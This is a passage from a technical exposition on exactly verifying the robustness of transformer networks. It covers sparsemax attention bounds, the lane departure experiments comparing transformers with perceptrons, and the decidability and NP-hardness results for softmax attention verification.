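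This limitation need not matter for a new system. A manufacturer that builds a lane departure warning system can train the sparsemax model, verify it and install the same model in its cars. The developer of a language model that already uses softmax would have to train a replacement and accept any loss in quality, and the proof would not apply to the old model. Similarly, robustness comparisons between sparsemax transformers and other networks do not carry over to softmax transformers. Liao and colleagues list better bounds for softmax as a next step, which might make its exact verification possible.

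At the scale of GPT-2 small, Somani verified a small circuit in a heavily modified model. The model had sparsemax attention, leaky ReLUs and no layer normalization. Somani also replaced selected attention heads with programs and retrained the parts that read their output. The circuit decides whether a single or a double quotation mark should close a quotation. The proof covers a fixed list of 1,280 prompts, and Somani states that the verified object is "not the unmodified model".

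The robustness part of that proof covers only changes of up to 0.01 in each coordinate of the vector that the circuit produces just before its output scores, rather than changes to the input. Only a linear map follows that vector, so a short formula gives the exact answer, and no attention layer has to process a perturbed input. Isolating a small circuit was also harder for the closely related task of choosing between a square and a curly closing bracket, where Somani obtained an exact circuit only by keeping all 144 attention heads.

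## Bounds, search and measured results for sparsemax transformers

The lane departure transformer is far smaller than GPT-2 small, but its exact verification covers the whole network, from the driving data to the predicted class. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022) used it in *Are Attention Networks More Robust?* to test whether networks with attention are more robust as well as more accurate than ordinary ones. The conference version, *Are Transformers More Robust?*, appeared in 2023 at SAFECOMP, a computer safety conference.

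### The network and the perturbation

Each time step has 14 features: the car's distance from the lane center, four velocities and accelerations, seven times to collision with surrounding vehicles, and two indicators of whether there is a lane to the left and to the right. The model predicts whether the car will depart to the left, to the right or not at all.

The transformer is the one-layer, two-head model of the earlier examples, with sparsemax attention and linearized layer normalization. Liao and colleagues put the size of their networks at about 1,600 neurons, although this one contains only 80 ReLUs. They perturb only the last time step and leave its two binary features unchanged, so the solver searches over 12 numbers. When they compare networks, they measure distance in the $\ell_1$ norm, so a radius of 0.03 allows a change of 0.03 in one normalized feature or 0.0025 in all 12 at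 once. Such changes could come from sensor noise or a hardware fault. The results do not cover a sensor with a constant offset, which would alter all ten time steps.

Gurobi 9.5 computes the minimum adversarial perturbation for each input. With the MIQCP encoding alone, it often needed more than an hour per input, so Liao and colleagues added two techniques to speed it up.

### Bounding each attention weight

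The simplest bounds on an attention weight are 0 and 1. Liao and colleagues narrow this range with the rule that Ataei later gave in closed form for softmax. To find the lowest possible weight of token $j$, they set its score to the lower end of its interval and all other scores to their upper ends. To find the highest, they do the reverse.

For softmax, the proof follows from the reciprocal form of the weight:

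$$a_j=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{l\ne j}e^{\,s_l-s_j}}.$$

Every term of the sum grows when $s_l$ rises and shrinks when $s_j$ rises. The weight is therefore smallest at the first corner of the score box and largest at the second. Both corners belong to the box, so the weight attains both limits and no narrower interval is valid. The weight also takes every value in between, because it varies continuously between the corners.

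The same corners work for sparsemax, where $p_j=\max(u_j-\tau,0)$. Raising another token's score either raises $\tau$ or leaves it unchanged, so $p_j$ cannot increase. Raising $u_j$ by $\delta$ raises $\tau$ by at most $\delta$, because raising all the scores by $\delta$ would raise $\tau$ by exactly $\delta$. So neither $u_j-\tau$ nor $p_j$ can decrease when $u_j$ rises.

As an example, take three tokens with scores of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.9, and let each score change by up to 0.2.

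| Token | Score | Sparsemax weight | Softmax weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.45 to 0.85 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 2 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.15 to 0.55 | 0.28 to 0.47 |
| 3 | −1.1 to −0.7 | 0 | 0.09 to 0.17 |

Token 1 has its lowest sparsemax weight when the scores are 0.3, 0.4 and −0.7. The first two tokens form the support, so the threshold is $(0.7-1)/2=-0.15$ and the weight is $0.3+0.15=0.45$. In the encoding without sorting, these intervals fix all three binary variables, because tokens 1 and 2 are always in the support and token 3 never is.

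The lane departure model has 200 attention weights, so the rule requires only 400 evaluations of sparsemax. Liao and colleagues report that the resulting intervals are usually about one-tenth as wide as the range from 0 to 1. The McCormick error in value mixing therefore falls by about the same factor.

Different weights may not reach their limits at the same time. In the example, the upper limits of tokens 1 and 2 add up to 1.4, but the weights must sum to 1. For softmax, *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) avoids this loss of precision by optimizing a weighted sum of all the weights over the score box. Some precision is still lost because the scores depend on the same perturbed features. If a perturbation raised all three scores by 0.2, the weights would not change, yet the rule would still return the wide intervals.

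The score intervals could also be tighter. Liao and colleagues replace the $\ell_1$ ball with a box in which every feature can change by the full radius at once. A first-layer key coordinate is a linear function of the perturbed features, with coefficients $w_d$. It can change by at most $\varepsilon\max_d|w_d|$ over the ball but by $\varepsilon\sum_d|w_d|$ over the box, which may be up to 12 times as much. Using the bound for the ball would narrow the first-layer intervals with almost no extra computation.

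### Searching in shells of growing radius

The second technique divides the ball around the input into shells and searches them from the inside out. With a radius of 0.05 and a step of 0.01, the first program covers distances from 0 to 0.01, the second covers distances from 0.01 to 0.02, and so on up to the fifth. Each program contains the constraint

$$\varepsilon_{\min}\le\|x-x_0\|_1\le\varepsilon_{\max}.$$

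No feature can change by more than $\varepsilon_{\max}$, so the early programs have much tighter bounds than a single program for the whole ball. In the first of the five shells, each feature varies over one-fifth of its full range. This cuts the McCormick error to about one twenty-fifth for a first-layer product of a query and a key that both vary. Liao and colleagues also expect counterexamples to lie close to the original input, in which case the search ends before reaching the larger shells.

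| Result in the current shell | Next step | Robustness value $r^*$ |
|---|---|---|
| Closest counterexample found | Stop | Equal to its distance |
| No solution | Search the next shell | Above $\varepsilon_{\max}$ |
| Timeout with a counterexample | Stop | Between $\varepsilon_{\min}$ and its distance |
| Timeout without a counterexample | Stop | At least $\varepsilon_{\min}$ |

The closest counterexample in the current shell is also the closest overall, because the earlier programs have ruled out all smaller distances. For the same reason, a timeout still leaves a valid lower bound. Suppose that $r^*$ is 0.023 and time runs out in the third shell before the solver finds a counterexample. The first two programs had no solution, so no input within a distance of 0.02 changes the answer. A solver working on the whole ball also keeps a lower bound on the distance, but that bound can stay at zero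 until time runs out.

The lower bound is valid only if the program includes every input in the shells it rules out. One version of the encoding uses a constant of $10^{-6}$ to separate positive from non-positive values of $\rho_k$ in the sparsemax support test, which excludes inputs for which some $\rho_k$ lies between 0 and $10^{-6}$. These inputs make up a very thin part of the neighborhood, but a proof based on this encoding does not cover them.

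Smaller steps do not always save time. The inner radius does not narrow the feature ranges, so a program for distances from 0.004 to 0.005 starts with the same ranges as one for distances from 0 to 0.005. With a step of 0.001, the solver may therefore repeat much of its work from one shell to the next.

### Solving times on five inputs

Liao and colleagues tested both techniques on five random inputs at a radius of 0.05, with a limit of about one hour per input. They ran the tests on a desktop processor using 18 threads.

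| Technique | Mean time (s) | Longest time (s) | Mean nodes (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2,367 | 3,603 | 9.33 |
| Interval analysis without the weight rule | 1,704 | 3,605 | 5.37 |
| Interval analysis with the weight rule | 950 | 2,937 | 3.06 |
| Shells, step 0.001 | 756 | 3,610 | 0.85 |
| Shells, step 0.005 | 278 | 1,277 | 0.28 |
| Shells, step 0.01 | 794 | 1,557 | 1.83 |
| Weight rule and shells, step 0.001 | 853 | 3,609 | 1.69 |
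| Weight rule and shells, step 0.005 | 297 | 1,413 | 0.51 |
| Weight rule and shells, step 0.01 | 223 | 644 | 0.49 |

The best combination reduces the mean time by a factor of about 11 and the number of nodes by a factor of about 19. The true saving in time is larger, because at least two of the five runs without either technique stopped at the time limit. Both of those runs ended with a lower bound of zero. The solver found a counterexample in one, with a remaining gap of 100%, and found none in the other. With the weight rule, the solver settled all five inputs even without shells.

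When Liao and colleagues used shells, the solver left an input unresolved only at the smallest step. After an hour, it had ruled out only five of the 50 shells without the weight rule, giving a lower bound of 0.005, and four with the rule, giving a lower bound of 0.004. With a step of 0.005, it found the exact value for the same input in less than 24 minutes.

The five inputs provide little evidence about how best to combine the techniques. The weight rule reduced the mean time from 794 to 223 seconds at a step of 0.01, but slightly increased it at both smaller steps. One hard input can also dominate the mean. With a step of 0.001 and no weight rule, one input took 3,610 of the 3,778 seconds spent on all five. Liao and colleagues note that the best step may differ from one input to another.

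Even at the fastest setting, the solver explored about 495,000 nodes per input, while the much larger digit classifier that Tjeng and colleagues verified needed fewer than two per image. Attention probably accounts for much of the difference, since it adds products and more than 2,000 binary variables. Training may also contribute, because Liao and colleagues did not train their transformer for robustness.

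### Accuracy of transformers and perceptrons

For comparison, Liao and colleagues built multilayer perceptrons, which are feedforward networks without attention, by replacing the transformer's attention stage with a second two-layer perceptron of width 16. They trained all the networks with the same optimizer, learning rate and number of epochs. The table gives the range of accuracies across versions with full, linearized and no layer normalization, again counting departure times within 0.1 seconds as correct.

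| Network | Direction, 1 layer | Time, 1 layer | Direction, 2 layers | Time, 2 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, sparsemax | 98.01–98.34% | 87.24–90.38% | 98.50–98.54% | 91.39–92.31% |
| Transformer, softmax | 97.95–98.21% | 87.11–88.03% | 98.55–98.64% | 91.21–91.88% |
| Perceptron, ReLU | 97.46–97.68% | 83.55–84.27% | 97.81–97.92% | 84.70–85.04% |
| Perceptron, tanh | 97.23–97.80% | 82.93–83.20% | 97.69–97.99% | 84.63–85.14% |

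In every column, the least accurate transformer is more accurate than the best perceptron. The advantage is small for direction but reaches several percentage points for time. Among the sparsemax transformers, the version without layer normalization is the most accurate in all four columns, so on this task a developer could omit normalization and simplify verification without losing accuracy.

The robustness comparison concerns only the predicted direction. Its first part compares the one-layer sparsemax transformer with the one-layer ReLU perceptron, both with linearized normalization. The transformer's accuracy is 98.31% and the perceptron's is 97.46%, so the transformer makes about a third fewer errors.

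### Sixty inputs, two networks

Liao and colleagues chose 60 random inputs that both networks classify correctly and computed their robustness values up to a radius of 0.03. The transformer was more robust on 26 inputs, less robust on 32 and equally robust on 2.

For some inputs, the solver needed more than an hour on the transformer, so Liao and colleagues used the lower bound instead. For each of these inputs, the lower bound exceeded the perceptron's robustness value. More time could therefore increase the transformer's lead but not change the count.

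A sign test shows whether the count is evidence of a difference. It leaves out the two ties and treats each of the other 58 inputs as a coin toss, with either network equally likely to be more robust. Under that assumption, a split at least as uneven as 32 to 26 occurs about 51% of the time, so the result is consistent with no difference. For significance at the usual 5% level, one network would have had to be more robust on at least 37 of the 58 inputs.

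The perceptron was more robust on 55% of the untied inputs, with a 95% confidence interval from about 42% to 67%, so either network could still be moderately more robust. The test ignores the size of each difference and assumes that the inputs are independent, which might not hold if several of them come from the same vehicle. Liao and colleagues conclude only that the transformer is not necessarily more robust despite its higher accuracy, and the data support this conclusion.

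### Ten networks at a smaller radius

For the second comparison, Liao and colleagues trained five transformers and five perceptrons and verified each on 20 inputs at a radius of 0.01, giving 100 network-input pairs for each type. All 100 perceptron pairs were robust, compared with 69 of the transformer pairs. The mean robustness value for the other 31 transformer pairs was 0.0041.

The 200 pairs are not independent, because each network contributes 20 results. If all the networks were tested on the same 20 inputs, an input close to the boundary between two classes could also account for several failures. If the pairs were independent, a difference this large would occur by chance less than once in a billion comparisons.

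A more cautious analysis treats each trained network as one observation. No single transformer can account for all 31 failures, because each faced only 20 inputs, so at least two of the five must have failed somewhere. If only two did, and the type of network made no difference, the chance that both would be transformers is

$$\frac{5}{10}\cdot\frac{4}{9}\approx 22\%.$$

If all five transformers had at least one failure, the corresponding chance would be 1 in 252, or about 0.4%. The published totals do not break down failures by network, so the second comparison is strong evidence about these networks but weaker evidence about newly trained ones.

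Both comparisons can hold if a transformer's robustness varies more from input to input than a perceptron's. Suppose a transformer has robustness values of 0.004 and 0.03 on two inputs, and a perceptron has values of 0.015 and 0.02 on the same inputs. Each network is more robust on one input, but at a radius of 0.01 the perceptron is robust on both and the transformer on only one. In a warning system, the inputs with the smallest robustness values matter most, so the second comparison is arguably more relevant to safety.

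### How the last time step affects the answer

The choice of perturbation may favor the perceptrons. The transformer's attention stage has $14\times 24=336$ weights for queries, keys and values and $8\times 14=112$ for the output, or 448 in total. A perceptron with 14 inputs, 16 hidden units and 14 outputs also has $14\times 16+16\times 14=448$ weights, while one that received all ten time steps at once would have 4,480. Liao and colleagues describe the two types of network as having similar numbers of parameters, so the perceptron probably processes each time step separately.

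In that case, the time steps do not affect each other until the network averages all ten, so perturbing the last step changes the class scores only through that step's one-tenth weight in the average.

Attention can give the last step more influence. A change in that step's value vector shifts the average head output by one-tenth of the change if every step gives it an attention weight of 0.1, and by the full change if the weight is 1. A transformer that has learned to rely on the latest driving data would therefore be more sensitive to a perturbation of the last step. The perturbation also changes the attention weights.

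This could explain the 31 failures even if attention doesn't make networks less robust in general. Two fairer tests would be to perturb all ten time steps, or to compare the transformer with a perceptron that combines information across time. The first would be much harder for the solver, because the number of products in the transformer would rise from 88 to 1,600.

### Vision studies and later work

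Liao and colleagues conclude that transformers are less robust than perceptrons in their settings. They present the second comparison as a counterexample to tests on vision tasks suggesting that transformers are generally more robust (Bhojanapalli et al., 2021; Shao et al., 2021).

The lane departure result is enough to refute a claim about all tasks, but it does not contradict what the vision studies measured. Those studies usually compare transformers with convolutional networks, not with perceptrons that process each token separately. Their images are also far larger than the driving data, and their transformers use softmax.

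The methods differ as well. An attack that works poorly against transformers can make them appear more robust than they are. Exact verification avoids this problem, but so far only for very small networks.

The vision results are disputed. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues argue that earlier studies compared networks of different sizes and trained them differently. Using a common training setup, they challenge the belief that transformers withstand adversarial attacks better than convolutional networks. Liao and colleagues largely avoid both problems because their networks are similar in size and use the same training settings.

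Nobody appears to have published a replication of the lane departure experiments or a larger exact study comparing transformers with perceptrons. By May 2026, the citation database Scopus listed three citations of the conference paper by Liao and colleagues. In November 2026, Ataei still cited their work as the exact method for sparsemax attention. Ataei computed exact worst cases only for single softmax heads of GPT-2 small with a fixed query, so these results do not show whether a complete transformer is robust.

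Verifiers now handle larger transformers than this one. The annual competition that Ladner and colleagues describe includes two image classifiers, one with two attention layers and the other with three. For each image, a verifier has 100 seconds to decide whether changing every color value by up to 1/255 can alter the class. The perturbation covers 3,072 numbers instead of 12, but the verifier checks only one radius and does not have to find the minimum perturbation. The organizers also removed images for which an attack had found a counterexample. The results therefore cannot show whether transformers are more or less robust than other networks.

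## What is undecided and what is provably hard

On some inputs, Gurobi ran for more than an hour without finding the exact robustness value of the lane departure transformer. A faster solver might have finished, but there are also mathematical limits that apply to every solver. No one knows whether an algorithm can settle every robustness query on a softmax transformer. Even where an algorithm exists, its running time may have to grow exponentially with the size of the model. Researchers disagree about whether softmax or the product of queries and keys causes the difficulty.

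### Tarski's exponential function problem

Alfred Tarski found an algorithm that decides whether any statement about real numbers is true, provided it uses only addition, subtraction, multiplication, comparisons, logical connectives and the phrases "for every" and "there is". He also asked whether an algorithm exists for statements that may include the exponential function. This question, known as Tarski's exponential function problem, has been open since the 1950s.

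Robustness queries on ReLU networks fall within the part that Tarski solved, because a ReLU is linear in each of two cases. So do queries on sparsemax transformers with ReLUs, because their other operations reduce to polynomials and case distinctions. If the weights and the radius are rational, as stored numbers are, Tarski's algorithm decides such a query even when the minimum margin $\gamma^*$ is exactly zero, a case in which spatial branching may never finish. However, the algorithm is far too slow to use on a real network.

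*Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) showed that questions about the outputs of a sigmoid network can be written as statements with exponentials. These questions are decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true. This unproved conjecture limits the algebraic relations that can hold between numbers and their exponentials.

Ivanov and colleagues proved decidability without the conjecture for networks with one hidden layer. Their result requires $e^b$ to be rational for every bias $b$, and $e^{u/d}$ to be rational for every input bound $u$, where $d$ is a fixed integer. Since $e^x$ is irrational for every nonzero rational $x$, no query with rational input bounds and a positive radius meets these conditions.

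Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) proved in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* that an algorithm for verifying all networks whose activations may include ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU exists if and only if one exists for Tarski's problem. NLReLU is a less common activation that computes $\ln(\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+1)$.

One half of the proof is a translation. It replaces each sigmoid $y=\sigma(x)$ with the equation $y(e^x+1)=e^x$, and an algorithm for Tarski's problem then settles the query. The other half must show that these networks can express logarithms and products. For $x$ between 0 and 1, the logarithm follows from

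$$\ln x=\sigma^{-1}(x)-2\tanh^{-1}(x)+\mathrm{NLReLU}(x).$$

At $x=0.5$, for example, the three terms are 0, −1.099 and 0.405, and their sum is −0.693, or $\ln 0.5$. Products of positive numbers then follow from $\ln(ab)=\ln a+\ln b$. This half depends on NLReLU, and Isac and colleagues list removing it as future work.

### From sigmoid networks to attention

The theorem does not cover attention, but attention can also be translated into exponentials. The quotient form of softmax uses only exponentials and products, and the rest of a transformer with ReLUs needs only polynomials and case distinctions. A positive answer to Tarski's problem would therefore make every robustness query on such a transformer decidable. The argument also covers the common tanh approximation of the GELU, but not the exact GELU, which contains an integral that no formula in exponentials and ordinary arithmetic can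 express.

The reverse direction needs a new argument, and no published proof appears to cover it. A softmax over scores of $t$ and 0 gives the first token a weight of $\sigma(t)$, so attention can already produce sigmoids. Attention also multiplies variables, which makes NLReLU unnecessary. Let the values of the two tokens be $-1$ and $y$. The head's output is then

$$-\sigma(t)+\bigl(1-\sigma(t)\bigr)y=\frac{y-e^t}{e^t+1},$$

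which is zero exactly when $y=e^t$. A second head can check a product. If the scores are $uv-w$ and 0 and the values are 1 and −1, the output is zero exactly when $w=uv$. Enough heads in parallel can therefore test any system of equations built from products and exponentials. According to a result of Macintyre and Wilkie that Isac and colleagues also use, an algorithm that decides whether such systems have solutions would settle Tarski's problem.

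This shows that verifying softmax attention is as hard as Tarski's problem if the inputs can be any real numbers and the property can be any combination of linear conditions. A robustness query is narrower because it restricts the inputs to a bounded neighborhood and concerns only the sign of a margin. Isac and colleagues prove that a slightly larger network can reduce any combination of linear conditions to the sign of one output. Their reduction adds an input that must be greater than 0 and at most 1. This range excludes its endpoint 0, but a norm ball includes its boundary, so the reduction does not produce an ordinary robustness query. It remains open whether robustness queries alone are as hard as Tarski's problem.

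Ties between class scores can be hard to recognize even at radius zero, where there is only one input to check. In a one-layer model with rational weights, the exponents in the softmax are algebraic numbers (roots of polynomials with integer coefficients). The Lindemann–Weierstrass theorem, which concerns exponentials of such numbers, makes it possible to decide whether two scores are equal. In a two-layer model, the exponents in the second layer themselves contain exponentials. Schanuel's conjecture, if proved, would cover these nested exponentials. Without it, calculating the difference between two scores to a million digits and finding only zeros does not establish that the scores are equal.

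### Why a tolerance restores decidability

A verifier that is allowed a small error does not need to recognize ties. Suppose that a margin changes by at most 10 times the largest change in any input coordinate, and that 12 coordinates can each change by up to 0.03 within the neighborhood. A verifier could divide this box into cubes with sides of 0.001 and evaluate the margin at the center of each. Every point in a cube is within 0.0005 of the center in each coordinate, so its margin is within 0.005 of the margin at the center. If the margin at each center is computed to within 0.005, the smallest computed value is within 0.01 of $\gamma^*$.

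A smallest value above 0.01 then proves robustness, and one below −0.01 comes from a counterexample. If the value lies in between, the verifier can repeat with smaller cubes, and it eventually reaches the right answer for every $\gamma^*$ other than zero. The example requires $60^{12}$, or about $2\times 10^{21}$, evaluations in the first round, so decidability in this sense does not guarantee a practical method.

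The tolerance has to permit either answer when the minimum margin is in a small band around zero. Moving the threshold from 0 to −0.01 would only move the tie to a minimum margin of exactly −0.01. Ivanov and colleagues use the related notion of δ-decidability, in which relaxing every constraint by a positive rational number δ makes the problem decidable.

Ties are therefore the only cases that cannot be resolved even in principle, as with spatial branching on products. If $\gamma^*$ passes straight through zero as the radius grows, the tie occurs only at the robustness value $r^*$, and the query can be resolved at any slightly different radius.

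### Hardness that does not come from attention

Verifying ReLU networks is decidable, but it is NP-complete even for simple properties, according to earlier work that Isac and colleagues review. If a counterexample exists, listing the phase of each ReLU is enough to demonstrate it, because a linear program can then find the input quickly. Nobody knows an efficient way to find the right phases, and one exists only if P = NP.

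Unlike a counterexample, a proof of robustness must account for every allowed input. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) draws the same distinction for language models that might reveal a secret. One leaking prompt is easy to check, but certifying that no prompt in a given set causes a leak is co-NP-complete for general models with deterministic outputs. Unless NP = co-NP, which most complexity theorists doubt, some safe models have no short proof of safety in any format. The same reasoning applies to robust ReLU networks, so better search rules cannot always keep a branch-and-bound proof short.

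This hardness extends to transformers with ReLUs because, if all the value matrices are zero, attention contributes nothing and the residual connections pass each token directly to the ReLU stage. Proving that attention itself is hard to verify therefore requires a model without ReLUs.

### One head and two tokens

Ataei gives such a proof for a single softmax head with two tokens and no MLP. It shows that finding the head's largest output is at least as hard as maximum cut, the NP-hard problem of dividing a graph's vertices into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups.

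The token that supplies the query carries a vector $u$, and the other token carries a vector $u'$. Every coordinate of both vectors can vary between −1 and 1. The head's weight matrices encode an integer matrix $Q$, so that the other token's score is

$$s=\frac{u^\top Q\,u'}{T},$$

where $T$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $Q$. The query token's own score is 0. The other token has a fixed value of 1 and the query token a fixed value of 0, so the output is $\sigma(s)$. It is largest when $u^\top Qu'$ is largest.

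Each coordinate of $u'$ stands for a vertex, and its sign shows which group the vertex is in. Every edge has two rows in $Q$, one with 1 and −1 in the columns of the edge's endpoints and the other with the signs reversed. If both endpoints are in the same group, the rows contribute nothing. If they are in different groups, the rows give 2 and −2, and the best choice of $u$ makes both contributions positive, adding 4 to the score. Values strictly between −1 and 1 cannot improve on ±1, because the score is linear in each coordinate separately.

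Any graph with three edges has $T=12$. In a triangle, at most two edges can run between the groups, so the largest score is $8/12$ and the largest output is 0.661. In a path of four vertices, all three edges can run between the groups, so the largest score is 1 and the largest output is 0.731. A verifier that decides whether the output can reach 0.7 therefore distinguishes the two graphs. An efficient verifier for all such heads would solve the maximum cut problem efficiently, which is possible only if P = NP.

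Ataei also proves that closely approximating the maximum can be just as hard as computing it exactly. If an efficient method always returned an upper bound that exceeded the true maximum by no more than 1/200 of the output's range, P would equal NP. This holds even for heads like the one above whose score varies over an interval of length between 1.12 and 2. Their outputs vary by less than 0.463, so the permitted error is at most about 0.0023.

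The proof divides $u^\top Qu'$ by an estimate of its maximum instead of by $T$, which keeps the range of scores wide enough. An efficient method estimates this maximum to within a factor of 1.785. An upper bound of the required accuracy would then determine the size of the maximum cut to within a factor of 1.038. Johan Håstad proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a factor below $17/16$ (about 1.063) unless P = NP.

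### What the hardness theorems assume

Both theorems require the query to vary together with a key, and they use box-shaped neighborhoods. The shape matters because it determines the largest possible value of $u^\top Qu'$. The table below covers two tokens whose vectors vary independently around zero with radius 1.

| Set for each vector | Largest value of $u^\top Qu'$ | For the triangle | Difficulty |
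|---|---|---|---|
| Box ($\ell_\infty$) | Infinity-to-one norm of $Q$ | 8 | NP-hard |
| Euclidean ball ($\ell_2$) | Spectral norm of $Q$ | 2.45 | Polynomial |
| $\ell_1$ ball | Largest absolute entry of $Q$ | 1 | Polynomial |

Ataei leaves open how hard the problem is for Euclidean balls when there are more keys or the values also vary. The last row follows because a linear function on an $\ell_1$ ball reaches its maximum at a corner, where only one coordinate is nonzero.

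A small change to the construction shows that perturbing a single token is enough for hardness. One token carries both $u$ and $u'$, while the other stays fixed with a score of 0. The perturbed token's score with itself is then $u^\top Qu'/T$, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. Verifying a model against changes to one word or one time step can therefore be NP-hard if the neighborhood is a box.

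The head dimension must also grow with the graph. For a connected graph, $Q$ has rank one less than the number of vertices, so a head of dimension 64 can encode a connected graph with at most 65 vertices. If the head dimension is fixed, the number of corners to check in this two-token problem grows only polynomially with the token dimension, but at a head dimension of 64 the exponent is about 63, so checking them all is impractical.

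Hardness theorems also concern the worst case over all possible weights. They show that no efficient method succeeds on every head, but training may produce heads that are much easier than those built from graphs. If a solver reached its time limit on GPT-2, that would not by itself show that one of the model's heads is a hard case of this kind.

### Softmax or the query–key product

Ataei attributes the difficulty to the product and writes that softmax is usually regarded as the obstacle. But earlier work did not always single out softmax. Shi and colleagues had already listed operations on two perturbed quantities among the main obstacles.

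Changing one part of the head at a time separates the two effects:

| Head | Exact encoding as an MIQCP | Worst case over boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, varying query | Impossible | NP-hard |
| Sparsemax, varying query | Possible | NP-hard |
| Softmax, fixed query | Impossible | Polynomial, to any chosen accuracy |

Verification remains hard with sparsemax because its output in the maximum cut construction, $(s+1)/2$, also increases with the score. With a fixed query, a single softmax head is easy to verify, even though the exponentials remain. For this case, Ataei calls a result exact if a method can compute the worst case to any prescribed accuracy, so the claim does not cover exact ties.

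Softmax is therefore the obstacle both to encoding the network exactly as a mixed-integer quadratic program and to guaranteeing that every tie can be settled. The query–key product makes a single head hard to verify within a tolerance.

Using more than one head adds a source of hardness besides the product. Feng and Stiller study attention with a fixed query over a finite choice of tokens, using exact rational weights. There is an efficient algorithm for certifying one head, but certifying two is co-NP-complete. They prove the two-head result using the partition problem, which asks whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums.

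A simple example shows how two heads can encode this problem. Take the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and let one token represent each number $w$. The first head gives the token an unnormalized weight of $w/6$ or $2w/6$, depending on which of two words appears there, and the second head reverses the two weights. Both heads also attend to a fixed token with weight 1 and value −1, while the other values are 0. If $S$ is the share of the total that belongs to the first group of numbers, the sum of the head outputs is

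$$-\frac{1}{2+S}-\frac{1}{3-S}.$$

Its maximum of −0.8 occurs only at $S=1/2$. The outputs therefore reach −0.8 exactly when the numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums, as they can here, since $1+2=3$. For a single head, multiplying an inequality by the denominator gives a sum of separate terms, one per token. For two heads, multiplying by both denominators creates products of terms from different tokens.

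When the numbers are large, an almost even division gives an output very close to −0.8. The margins in this proof can therefore be exponentially small, and a tolerance might hide the difference. Feng and Stiller show that the problem remains hard at larger margins if the number of heads can grow. It also remains hard for two attention layers with one head each. Their results concern sets of prompts and families of specially constructed models, so they do not establish how hard it is to verify a particular pretrained model.

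### Inputs of any length

Some papers prove that transformer verification is undecidable, but most of them study a different task and so do not settle the question that Tarski's problem leaves open. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) ask whether a transformer accepts any input at all. The input can be any sequence of words from a finite vocabulary and does not have to resemble a given example.

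The proof uses a tiling problem. Given a set of tiles, rules about which ones may be next to each other, and specified first and last tiles, the problem is to decide whether the tiles can fill a triangular area of some size. A sequence of tokens lists the tiles row by row. The transformer uses hard attention and positional information to find each tile's neighbors and check the rules, and it accepts the sequence exactly when the tiling is valid. No algorithm can solve every such problem because the area can be arbitrarily large.

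| Allowed inputs | Result |
|---|---|
| Any length | Undecidable |
| Any length, with precision growing as the logarithm of the length | Undecidable |
| At most $n$ tokens, with $n$ in unary | NP-complete |
| At most $n$ tokens, with $n$ in binary | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Any length, with fixed-width arithmetic | Decidable but NEXPTIME-hard |

Writing $n$ in unary takes $n$ symbols, so the size of the problem grows with the length of the input. In binary, a short number can specify an exponentially long input. NEXPTIME is the counterpart of NP in which checking a proposed solution may take exponential time.

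Sälzer and colleagues note that their undecidability and hardness proofs rely on hard attention and might not extend to softmax. Later work covers some softmax models. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* mentions a 2026 proof that verification is undecidable for softmax transformers with finite but unbounded precision. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) studies softmax with scores multiplied by the logarithm of the input length. Without this factor, softmax attention cannot stay concentrated on a few positions as the input grows.

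*The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) proves undecidability for very simple transformers with no positional encodings and no masking. The proof uses Hilbert's tenth problem, the problem of deciding whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, which no algorithm can solve in general. The number of times a word appears in an input can represent a whole number of any size. If solutions can be real numbers instead, Tarski's algorithm decides whether the equation has one.

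A local robustness query fixes the number of tokens, so undecidability proofs that rely on unbounded word counts do not apply. If the perturbation replaces words, there are only finitely many inputs to check. If it changes the embeddings continuously, the variables are real numbers in a bounded set, and only queries whose minimum margin is exactly zero might be undecidable.

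## Cases where softmax attention can be solved exactly and fast

The hardness proofs for a single head rely on a query that varies together with a key. Without that combination, softmax attention can be much easier to verify, despite its exponentials. An algorithm can find the worst case of one row of attention without integer variables if the scores range over a box and the values are fixed. The same is true if the query is fixed and the keys vary independently, or if each position has a list of allowed tokens.

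As before, let $h_j$ be the amount that token $j$ would contribute to the margin if it received all the attention. A row that attends to $K$ tokens then contributes

$$F=\sum_{j=1}^{K}a_jh_j=\frac{\sum_j e^{s_j}h_j}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

The denominator is positive, so $F$ is below a number $\lambda$ exactly when

$$\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{s_j}(h_j-\lambda)<0.$$

This rearrangement replaces the fraction with a sum with one term per token. If the terms can vary independently, each can be minimized separately.

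### Scores in a box

Suppose the $h_j$ are fixed and each score $s_j$ can vary independently within its own interval. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, May 2026) gives an exact algorithm for the smallest value of $F$ over this score box. Let $y_j=e^{s_j}$, which ranges from $L_j$ to $U_j$.

Their proof first shows that some vertex of the box attains the minimum. With every $y_j$ except $y_i$ held constant, the fraction is

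$$F=\frac{h_iy_i+A}{y_i+D},\qquad A=\sum_{j\ne i}h_jy_j,\qquad D=\sum_{j\ne i}y_j,$$

and its derivative with respect to $y_i$ is $(h_iD-A)/(y_i+D)^2$. The numerator does not contain $y_i$, so $F$ rises throughout the interval, falls throughout it or stays constant. One of the two endpoints is therefore at least as good as any point between them. Starting from any minimizer and moving one coordinate at a time to its better endpoint leads to a vertex with the same value.

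A box has $2^K$ vertices, which is too many to check for long inputs. The second part of the proof reduces the number to $K+1$. Let $\lambda^*$ be the minimum of $F$. The sum $\sum_j(h_j-\lambda^*)y_j$ is never negative in the box and is zero at a minimizer of $F$, so a minimizer of $F$ also minimizes this sum. Each term depends on a single $y_j$ and is smallest at $y_j=U_j$ if $h_j<\lambda^*$, or at $y_j=L_j$ if $h_j>\lambda^*$. If $h_j=\lambda^*$, the term is zero for every $y_j$.

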